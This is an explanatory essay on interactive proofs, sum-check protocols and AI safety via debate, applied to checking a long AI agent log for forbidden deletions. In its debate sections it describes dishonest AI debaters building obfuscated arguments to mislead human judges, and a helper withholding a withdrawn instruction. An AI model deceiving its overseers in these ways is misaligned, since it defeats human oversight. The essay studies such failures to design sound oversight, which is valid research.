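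Some proofs of this kind work without random coin flips, so the reader has no secret for an AI to discover. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Graph Property Certification* (2025), for example, studies the case where the reader receives a certificate before the text and must never accept a false one.

*Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow* (Trabelsi, 2026) gives a short proof of the largest possible flow from one point in a network to another. The text lists the network's links and their capacities, and the helper claims that the largest flow is exactly p units. To show that no more than p units can flow, the helper needs only one bit for each point, which marks its side of a bottleneck. The obvious way to show that p units can flow is to give the amount on every link, and a network of 1,000 points can have nearly a million links. Trabelsi's helper instead proves both parts of the claim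 with one number for each point, which can be thought of as its height. The flow along a link follows from its capacity and the difference in height between its ends, and a fixed height separates the two sides of the bottleneck.

As they read the links, the readers keep a running balance for each point and check at the end that inflow nearly equals outflow. Rounding the heights causes small errors, but across any cut through the network these add up to less than one unit, which can't change the answer because capacities are whole numbers. If every capacity is 1, the certificate for 1,000 points takes about 35,000 bits. If the helper sends the proof after the text, the readers can use a secret random point, as they do for the approvals, and the total is still roughly proportional to the number of points. In 2016, Thaler had asked whether any method could do much better than the square of the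 number of points.

### Several rounds with the helper

Checking the approvals takes far fewer bits of communication if the readers can question the helper. Aaronson and Wigderson note that about n^(1/3) log n bits are enough if the readers send one challenge and the helper sends a second message, and about n^(1/4) log n are enough with one more exchange. With unlimited rounds, the readers need only about log n log log n bits. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in the early 1990s.

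In the sum-check version, each approval has twenty coordinates, the bits of its number, instead of a row and a column. This allows for 2²⁰ approvals, slightly more than a million. Exactly one polynomial F in twenty variables, with degree at most one in each, gives the number of times the agent used each approval. The helper claims that the sum of F(F − 1) over all the approvals is zero.

Before they start reading, the readers pick twenty secret random numbers, r₁ to r₂₀. As they go through the log, they compute the value of F at the point (r₁, …, r₂₀) by adding a product of twenty factors for each payment. The kth factor is rₖ if the kth bit of the approval's number is 1, and 1 − rₖ if that bit is 0. If they again use a prime just above 2⁴⁰, their note contains 21 numbers of 41 bits each, or 861 bits, compared with about 41,000 bits for the grid.

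The questioning starts when they have finished reading:

1. The helper adds up F(F − 1) over all the approvals with the first coordinate left as an unknown X, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁(X) of degree at most 2. The readers check that g₁(0) + g₁(1) is zero, as the helper claims, and then reveal r₁.
2. The helper sets the first coordinate to r₁, leaves the second as X, and sends g₂(X). The readers check that g₂(0) + g₂(1) equals g₁(r₁), and reveal r₂.
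3. They continue in the same way until the helper has sent g₂₀(X). The readers then check that g₂₀(r₂₀) equals z(z − 1), where z is the value of F they computed while reading.

If the agent used some approval twice, the true g₁ would fail the first check, so the helper has to send a false one. A false g₁ agrees with the true one for at most two values of X, so its value at r₁ is almost certainly wrong. The helper then has to send a false g₂ to support that wrong value, and so on until the last round, when the readers know the right answer. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) bounds the chance of error by the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. Here the bound is 40/2⁴⁰, or about one in 27 billion. The entire exchange takes about 3,200 bits.

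Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this approach from sums to any calculation that a circuit, a network of simple arithmetic steps, can do. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) adapts their protocol to a reader with a small memory. The memory needed grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The number of rounds grows with that logarithm times the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of steps that must be done in order. Many useful calculations have shallow circuits, which keeps the number of rounds down.

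The secret numbers work only once, because by the end of the exchange the helper knows nearly all of them and could prepare a false answer to the next question. Thaler calls most of these protocols "one-shot" for this reason. Readers who expect to ask ten questions can keep ten separate sets of secrets, which take 8,610 bits in this example. If they run out, somebody has to go through the log again.

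Readers can get around this with cryptography if they are willing to assume that the helper can't break it. Thaler describes a simple scheme in which the readers digitally sign each fact together with its position, then give everything to the helper to store. To answer a question about machine 14,207, the helper returns that machine's result with its signature. The readers need to keep only the key, and they can ask as many questions as they like. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it doesn't hold against a helper with unlimited computing power.

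### When a proof costs more than it saves

For some problems, checking takes more communication with a helper than without one. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2018), in *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams*, found the first case where a proof saves almost no communication, a version of INDEX in which very few of Alice's bits are ones. Thaler (2014), in *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams*, added two problems about networks. Ghosh and Shah then showed that using a proof to make Alice's message substantially shorter can require exponentially more total communication than using no proof.

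Their main example, Equals-Index, resembles checking a backup. Suppose the first half of a log contains 200 files of one million bits each, and the second half contains a restored copy of one of them. Bob knows which file the copy should match and wants to check that it does. Without a helper, Alice can send a short fingerprint of each file. For p files of q bits, the one-way message needs a number of bits proportional to p + log q, which is only about 220 here.

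Ghosh and Shah proved that Alice's note can grow more slowly than the number of files only if the helper's proof grows faster than the length of a file. Otherwise, to look up one of pq facts, the helper could send Bob the block of q facts that contains it and then help him check that the block matches Alice's. This would solve INDEX with a proof of about q bits and a note much shorter than p, so the product hv would fall below the minimum for INDEX.

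This loses little in practice, because 200 fingerprints are already short. Ghosh and Shah prove a similar result for counting distinct items, but it applies only if an item can appear an exponentially large number of times, which is impossible in a log that anyone could read. In texts of ordinary length, a helper does make counting distinct items easier. Counting exactly how many different files an agent touched normally requires notes proportional to the number of files, but with a helper, proofs and notes of about n^(2/3) log n bits are enough. A helper is most useful when the readers would otherwise have to pass on many separate facts.

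### From human judgements to exact symbols

A helper shortens the notes but doesn't reduce the amount of reading. In every protocol where the helper's proof comes after the text, someone has to read each chunk to update the running values, so the million-word log still takes 70 hours.

A computer also has to do the arithmetic, and it could often manage without the helper. One million yes-or-no facts take up 125 kilobytes, so software could store the list and look for repeats. The research was about businesses with billions or trillions of transactions that rely on a cloud service they don't fully trust. Few reviews of an AI's output involve that many facts. The hard part of reviewing a log is usually getting the facts out of the text.

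The algebra needs those facts in exact form. Daruki, Thaler and Venkatasubramanian (2015), in *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis*, had to round points in space to a fine grid before they could apply these methods to geometry. Reviewers would have to turn each judgement into bits, one chunk at a time, under rules agreed on beforehand. That is easy for numbered approvals but harder for saved data. The reader of chunk 12 would have to mark every file the user wants to keep, and later readers would mark every file the agent deletes. The log would be acceptable if the two sets had no files in common. But the user in chunk 12 said to keep "all saved data", and a reader who has seen only that chunk can't list the files this covers. Someone would later have to decide whether the old sessions count as saved data, which is the judgement the review was meant to check.

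Polynomials also magnify small disagreements. If the helper and one reader disagree about a single entry, the proof will almost certainly fail, just as it would if the helper were lying. If the readers make 20,000 judgements and an honest helper predicts each one correctly 99.99% of the time, the helper gets them all right only about 14% of the time, so the readers would reject most good logs. They can avoid this by showing the helper their recorded judgements while keeping the random numbers secret. The proof then shows that those judgements have the required property, but it can't show that they were right.

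Readers can use a helper more directly by having it quote the text. Suppose they fingerprint every 500-word passage as they go and keep the random number used to compute the fingerprints secret. When the reader of chunk 160 reaches the deletion, the helper sends a passage from chunk 12, and software uses the fingerprints to check that it is genuine. The fingerprints of all 1,590 earlier passages take about 51,000 bits, which the software can carry. The reader reads only the 5,000-word chunk and the 500-word quotation, which fit the 5,500-word budget. If the readers' own computer holds a reliable copy of the log, they don't need the fingerprints.

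A genuine quotation can still mislead if the user withdrew the instruction later, in chunk 90, and the helper doesn't mention it. A helper arguing for acceptance of the log also has no reason to bring up chunk 12, but a second helper arguing for rejection would have one.

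## Two competing debaters and a judge who reads a few bits

When one AI alleges wrongdoing in the log and another disputes it, the accuser can point to the instruction in chunk 12, and the defender can point to any withdrawal of that instruction in chunk 90. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such debates in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge alone.

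In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides who won. Developers train both AIs to win. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

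"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, then changes back when the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments rather than covering the merits of every destination, and each debater steers it towards the other's weakest point. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's claims, which keeps the debate short.

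The same approach can settle questions about quantities that the judge could never count. Suppose the defender claims that there are 12 primes up to 32, which is one too many. It must also say how many are in each half, perhaps 6 up to 16 and 6 from 17 to 32. The first figure is right, so the accuser disputes the second, and the defender has to split that range too. After five splits, the defender has claimed that a particular number, say 27, is prime, and the judge can check that. Similarly, if the agent claims 48,210 test runs in its closing report and the accuser disputes the total, eight splits narrow the dispute to one of the log's 200 chunks, which the judge can read in 21 minutes.

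Irving and colleagues analyzed which questions debate can settle, assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning the judge's number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one helper who offers a proof, the judge can answer those in NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, the judge could determine who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

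### Showing a judge six pixels

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel of the digit at a time, for a total of four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones.

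| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar free to switch digits | With debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, an image counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat each of the nine false digits. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit in advance helped the honest debater a lot, because it could then choose pixels that ruled out that digit.

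The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the debaters were search programs that could try out their moves on the judge, and recognising a digit takes no reasoning about language. But it had the same structure as a piecewise review, since the judge saw very little of what the debaters saw in full.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, in which each debater could reveal one pixel of a photograph of a cat or a dog. They found that the limit hardly mattered, because a debater could state the colour of any pixel, and an opponent who knew the statement was false could win by revealing that pixel. If the opponent didn't reveal it, the judge could take the statement as true.

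### Earlier work on competing provers

Theorists studied judges with two opposing advisers long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. In that version, the judge questions each adviser, or prover, in private. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of private questions, and every problem solvable in exponential time with a polynomial number of rounds.

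Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, asked how little a judge can read of a debate between two candidates, imagining the judge as a busy voter. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can settle any question in PSPACE by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, and reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long the debate is.

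But Condon and colleagues don't count reading the question itself toward the few bits the voter may read. When the question is whether a million-word log is acceptable, reading the log is most of the work.

### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues charge the judge for both in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Let f be a yes-or-no function of an n-bit text x, known to everyone. Both debaters see x. One argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1, and they take turns to write bits a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on up to aₖ, bₖ. The judge then reads ℓ bits from x and the transcript, using the bits read so far to choose where to look next, and announces a verdict V(x, a, b). The arrangement is correct if the debater on the right side can always win, whatever the other writes. For a text with f(x) = 1, this means

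for every a₁ there is a b₁ … for every aₖ there is a bₖ such that V(x, a, b) = 1

and a matching condition applies when f(x) = 0. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which a correct arrangement exists. The definition sets no limit on how much the debaters write or compute.

If f depends on every bit of the text, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. The judge starts at one position, moves to one of two positions depending on the bit there, then to one of four, and so on. Over all possible runs, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions. These must include every position in the text, because otherwise the judge would give the same verdict on two texts that differ only at a missing position and have different right answers. For a text of one million bits, a judge who reads 19 bits can reach only 524,287 positions, so the judge must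 read at least 20.

### Following a circuit down to one bit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two general methods that come close to this minimum. Both start from a circuit for f, made of gates that each combine two bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on its longest path.

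The first method adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuit depth, and gives

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1

Suppose the accuser says that the agent used one of the million numbered approvals in both halves of the log. The text has two bits for each approval, which record whether the agent used it in the first half and whether it did so in the second. One AND gate for each approval tests whether the agent used it in both halves, and a tree of OR gates 20 levels deep combines the results.

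The debaters start at the output and work back towards the text. An OR gate outputs 1 only if one of its inputs is 1, so at each OR gate the accuser has to point to an input that it says is 1, which takes one bit. After 20 such bits they reach an AND gate, which stands for a single approval. The defender says that this gate outputs 0, so it has to point to the half that did not use the approval. The judge reads these 21 bits, which lead to one position in the text, and then the bit at that position, for a total of 22. The minimum for a text of two million bits is 21.

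### Cross-examination

Following a path is a poor method for a circuit that is deep but not very large. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination, which researchers at OpenAI had added to debate in 2020. It has four steps:

1. The defender, who argues that f(x) = 0, writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. The accuser points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if the defender wrote a 1 there.
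3. The judge reads which gate the accuser chose, the value the defender gave for it, and the values of its two inputs.
4. The accuser wins if that value is wrong or if the chosen gate is the output and its value is 1. Otherwise the defender wins.

Naming a gate takes log₂(size) bits and the values take three more, so

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

If the defender's answer is false, at least one of its gates must be wrong, because a circuit whose gates all follow from their inputs has the right output. But a single wrong gate can produce a false answer. Suppose the defender claims that the text 1011 contains an even number of ones. The circuit records after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0).

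| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender's record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The defender's record is wrong in three of four places, but only one step is wrong. At position 2 the text has a 0, so the record should have stayed at 1. Positions 3 and 4 follow correctly from that mistake. A judge who checked one step at random would probably miss it, but the accuser can point to position 2. For a text of one million bits, this circuit is 999,999 gates deep, and cross-examination requires the judge to read 23 bits.

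The defender has to write the whole record before the accuser chooses a gate. If the defender could wait to fill in each value until asked, it could make every step look right on its own. Similarly, the liar in the MNIST experiment did better when it could switch digits.

### Twenty bits or forty-three

*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of one million bits, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". But that figure is the lower bound. With cross-examination, both the number of queries and the amount the defender has to write depend on the size of the circuit.

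| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Amount the defender writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (n) | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| 1 billion | 33 | 125 megabytes |
| 1 trillion (n²) | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| 1 quintillion (n³) | 63 | 125 petabytes |

The judge still reads very little, as even 63 bits take up less space than two English words. But each extra bit the judge reads allows a circuit twice as large, which doubles the amount the defender has to write. Better debate formats also require more writing for larger circuits. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* improved on Condon and colleagues' construction, but its debates are still slightly longer than the number of gates in the circuit they check.

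### Which problems a few bits can decide

The main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* is that the functions with a debate query complexity of at most a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and an advice string of polynomial length that is the same for all texts of a given length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that every such problem needs only a few queries. They start with a debate of the 2018 kind, in which the judge reads everything and then calculates the verdict. A polynomial-size circuit can do this calculation, so the defender adds one more message giving the value of every gate in the circuit, and the accuser points to one gate. The judge checks only that gate, which is one step of the calculation the judge would otherwise have done. If the circuit has n³ gates, the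 check requires reading 3 log₂ n + 3 bits.

Conversely, if a judge needs to read only c log₂ n bits for some constant c, it can look at no more than nᶜ positions over all possible runs. The debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, because an honest debater can imagine an arbitrary reply to the missing round and continue from there. This shortens the debate to polynomial length. The judge can then use a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, to look up where to read next and what to conclude, so the procedure is an ordinary debate that decides the problem.

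Even with two debaters, a judge would have to read more than 999,900 bits to check most yes-or-no functions of a million bits. This follows from counting, since there are far more such functions than ways for a judge to read a few bits. The functions people want to check are hardly ever of this kind, because somebody can usually describe a procedure for computing them.

### Coin tosses save little

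Randomness helps a judge much less than it helped in comparing two contracts, where it shortened the note from one million bits to 80. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on every bit of an n-bit text, a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

For any position, there are two texts that differ only there and have different right answers. If the defender and the accuser each argue honestly about the text for which they are right, their transcript is the same whichever text is real, so the judge must read the bit at that position to know which side to believe. For any given outcome of the coins, a judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach fewer than one-eighth of the positions. For the other seven-eighths, the judge gives both texts the same verdict and is wrong about one of them, so the error rate is at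 least 7/16, which is more than a third.

Condon and colleagues' voter needed only a fixed number of bits because the bits it read from the text did not count. For harder functions, coin flips may reduce the number of bits needed by somewhat more than three, but never by more than about the logarithm of the combined length of the text and the debate.

### A link to circuit size

The bound for cross-examination also implies that a lower bound on the bits a judge needs gives a lower bound on circuit size. If somebody proved that a judge needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem, then log₂(size) + 3 would have to be at least log₂ n + 6, so every circuit for the problem would have at least 8n gates. Such a proof would have been a breakthrough in February 2026. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) puts the best lower bounds then known for specific functions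 at about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and 3.1n for circuits whose gates may combine two bits in any way.

An AI has since beaten both. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted a paper by an unreleased model on how fast computers can multiply matrices. One step in the paper is a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the bound is n times a power of log n, and that it took two outside mathematicians to notice its importance. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the computer-checked proof and proved that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits with two-input gates. Nobody has yet worked out the power of log n, so it isn't clear how long a list must be before the bound passes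 8n.

A problem that needs large circuits doesn't necessarily need a long debate. One example is checking whether a list contains a repeat, as a reviewer does when looking for an approval that the agent used twice. Suppose the log lists one million payments, each with a 20-bit approval number. The accuser names two payments that it says have the same number, which takes 40 bits. If the numbers differ, the defender names a binary digit where they do, which takes 5 bits, and the judge reads that digit in both numbers, which takes 2 more. The total is 47 bits, and the debaters write almost nothing. Cross-examination of a circuit that sorts the list could reduce the judge's total to about 38 bits, but the defender would have to write out roughly 20 billion values.

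### Why the linear lower bounds do not apply

Readers who each hold half the log need a number of bits proportional to n to rule out an approval used twice, while a judge with two debaters needs 22 bits. The lower bound for the readers does not apply to the debate because each debater has seen both halves.

The proof for protocols without randomness relied on a mixed log. Alice and Bob each saw a familiar half of it, so they missed the approval that appeared in both halves. An accuser who sees the whole log can name that approval.

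The judge doesn't have to be a single person. Aaronson and Wigderson suggested a version of communication complexity in which Alice and Bob hold half the text each and two competing provers see all of it. Kol and Raz prove that if a circuit of size s and depth d computes f, then r rounds with the provers need a number of bits that grows as

d^(1/r) × (a power of log s)

With enough rounds, the number of bits needed is just a power of log s. For the approvals, one round and 41 bits are enough, because the accuser can name the repeated approval to Alice and Bob just as a single helper could.

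When no approval appears in both halves, the accuser has none to name. A single helper needed a proof of about 62,000 bits for this case, but Alice and Bob could check that proof. In a debate, they accept the log because no accusation survived a check. This is sound only if the accuser would have found and made any valid accusation, which the theory assumes.

In practice an accuser may miss some contradictions. If one log in ten contains a contradiction and the accuser catches 90% of those logs, about one in 90 of the logs that pass will still contain one. The judge can't tell these from the sound ones, because the accuser hasn't pointed to anything to check in either.

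### The million-word log

An accuser who claims that the agent deleted data it was told to keep has to give the locations of the instruction and the deletion in the log. In a log of n = one million words, each location takes 20 bits, so the accusation takes 40 bits, or 2 log₂ n. Readers in a chain would have to pass along every instruction in case a later action broke it, but the accuser knows which instruction matters because it has already seen the deletion.

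The 40 bits only identify the two passages, which the judge still has to read. If each passage is 500 words long, reading both takes about four minutes, compared with 70 hours for the log. If the defender responds by pointing to a withdrawal in chunk 90, that adds 20 bits and about two minutes of reading. The accuser may reply that the user repeated the instruction in chunk 130. A judge limited to 5,500 words can read eleven such passages, or fewer if the debaters also add their own arguments.

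The defender has nothing to do for the simplest accusations, because the judge can see from the two passages whether an approval number appears in both. The defender is useful when a third passage, such as the withdrawal in chunk 90, could change the verdict and the accuser has no reason to mention it.

Irving and colleagues also require that whatever the debaters reveal be genuine. The judge's software can ensure this with fingerprints or a reliable copy of the log.

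### Human judgement as one step of a computation

The two passages may leave the judge with a question that no circuit can answer, such as whether old sessions count as "all saved data". The one-helper proofs did not allow for such questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can write down. Some central theorems about single provers, including the theorem that they can prove anything in PSPACE, are false for calculations that consult a black box, but two competing provers can still convince a judge of the results.

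The paper also deals with a weakness of the 2018 theory, in which an honest debater might need exponentially more computing power than any real system has. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which need human judgement. Under cross-examination, the judge checks only the one step that the accuser disputes. The honest debater does the task once, using about T log T steps of computing, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is. The "doubly efficient" in the title refers to these two savings.

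The paper's motivating example is an AI that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage of a very long document has to be right. Only a person can say what some of the passages mean, but paying experts to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. In a debate, the experts see only a few sentences that the opposing AI picks out, and the number of sentences doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

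The debaters can use what they have already learned to predict what people would say, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking people only during training. When the system is in use, the first AI's output stands unless the second points out a flaw.

### When people disagree

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender gives the probability that a human rater would call a certain study flawed, say 75%, instead of stating that it is flawed. If the accuser disputes this probability, the judge asks many raters, and the defender wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%. If the accuser doesn't object, they each contribute a random number, and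 the sum decides which answer they carry forward, so neither controls the outcome.

The number of ratings the judge needs depends on how much small errors affect the final answer. Suppose that moving every rater's probability by up to one percentage point moves the probability of the final answer by less than K points. The judge then needs a number of ratings proportional to K², which doesn't depend on the length of the task if K doesn't. In the worst case, K is proportional to T, the number of steps in the task. The method saves work only if K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 for a task of one million steps.

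The constant is also large. With the figures in the paper's protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A more careful proof could probably reduce this number a lot, but any method needs thousands of ratings to tell whether raters say yes 75% or 74% of the time. So a protocol with a fixed number of queries needs few ratings when people nearly always agree, as they would about most sentences in a contract, and many when the case depends on a close call.

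### Work that moves to the debaters

In all of these schemes, the debaters, rather than the judge, read the whole log. The accuser also has to search it for conflicts. A log cut into 2,000 passages has about two million pairs, any of which might be contradictory.

Cross-examination also requires a written record of every intermediate step. Suppose the user gave 5,000 instructions and the agent deleted files 30 times. To show that no deletion broke an instruction, the defender compares every deletion with every instruction, in 150,000 comparisons. At 25 words each, the record is 3.75 million words long, nearly four times the length of the log. The accuser needs 18 bits to name one comparison, and the judge reads that comparison and the two passages it compares. An AI can write such a record quickly, but someone must first decide which comparisons are needed to check the property.

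Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a key limitation, which is that their theorems cover only tasks for which the AI can write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. A capable system may reach a correct conclusion without being able to produce such a record. Even with a complete record, the honest debater has to find the false step, and it may fail if its opponent has deliberately written an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that nobody can locate the flaw.

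## Where the debate guarantees depend on their assumptions

A judge who reads only a few bits can rely on a debate if the honest debater can find its opponent's false step and the judge can evaluate that step correctly without reading much else. The debaters must also aim for opposite verdicts. Each assumption can fail, and researchers have partial remedies for most of the failures.

### Flaws that nobody can find

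Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both sides knew the conclusion was false but neither knew which step was wrong.

For example, a calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If N is a prime other than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can quickly show in the same way that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found those two primes.

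Suppose a dishonest defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The defender splits the possible factors, up to the square root, into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The accuser knows that one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, so it has to guess. The defender then splits the chosen half again, and the accuser would need to guess right about a thousand times in a row. The same splitting method exposed a wrong count of the primes up to 32 only because the accuser could count them.

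Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build an argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that subclaim, then repeats this many times. If its answer is wrong, it ends up with many plausible claims, some of them false, and doesn't know which ones are false.

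An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Both may be long, and in both cases the opponent will insist that some step is probably wrong. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss it 99% of the time. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 55%.

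Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust little beyond what the debaters could verify. In complexity theory terms, the set of questions a debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to roughly those whose answers a single untrusted helper could prove to a judge who can use randomness.

This may not matter much for the million-word log. If the defender writes out all 150,000 comparisons between deletions and instructions, an AI accuser can check every one of them. Doubly-efficient debate relies on writing everything out in this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible, because a calculation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in human-readable form. The debaters would then have to break the argument down as they go and explore only part of it, which gives a dishonest debater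 room to obfuscate.

### A prover and an estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A first version appeared in 2025, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed an error in its main theorem.

One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to decide directly.

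The prover scores points by correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low, and scores more for larger errors. The protocol compares each estimate with the estimator's own figures for the subclaims beneath it, except in the last round, when it compares the estimate with the person's answer.

Suppose a dishonest prover's conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all. These figures are consistent, because the estimator is certain that one subclaim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and announces that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average it gains

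0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover therefore gets nothing for its obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never found the false subclaim.

A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. If all 100 subclaims are true, the estimator can still give each one a 99% probability and deny the conclusion, and the prover can expose an error of only one percentage point. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a conclusion that needs 100 true subclaims, ρ is 100.

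Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies found it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

Their main theorem has two parts. An honest prover that can answer all of its own subclaims and has a stable argument with d levels earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. In the other direction, for any prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average score to at most

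(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. If η is small enough, a prover does best by answering correctly. A prover with a true answer but no stable argument for it loses, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

The estimator may need far more computing power than the prover. With q subclaims in each round and a question of n bits, the proof gives it a circuit whose size grows as

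q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

and each gate in that circuit may run the prover once. The first two factors multiply to 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five, and about 11 billion for ten. The margin η also has to be smaller than the honest prover's score, which for ρ = 4 and five levels may be only 1/4,096, so dividing by η² adds a factor of at least 17 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might manage with much less. But the theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs to know the true answers, which could take exponential time to find.

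The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds research on these problems, has published a list of gaps based on the 2025 version. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether the estimator could work with less computing power, whether the prover could work with less accurate estimates of its own, and how to restore the counterarguments that the protocol gave up. UK AISI expects most real reasoning to contain at least one unstable step, such as an early interpretation of the question that, if wrong, ruins everything after it.

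Stability also requires evidence that doesn't all fail together. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset are little better than one. UK AISI lists determining whether pieces of evidence are independent as an open problem.

Reviewers of a long log will often need to establish very unstable claims. The claim that no deletion broke an instruction is false if even one of 150,000 comparisons finds a violation, so ρ is 150,000. Repeatedly halving the set of comparisons gives each level a ρ of 2, but it takes 18 levels, and the honest prover's guaranteed score falls below one in 500,000. Prover-estimator debate is better suited to questions such as whether most of a report's sources support its recommendation. The accuser still has to check every comparison to rule out even one forbidden deletion.

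### Steps that depend on distant context

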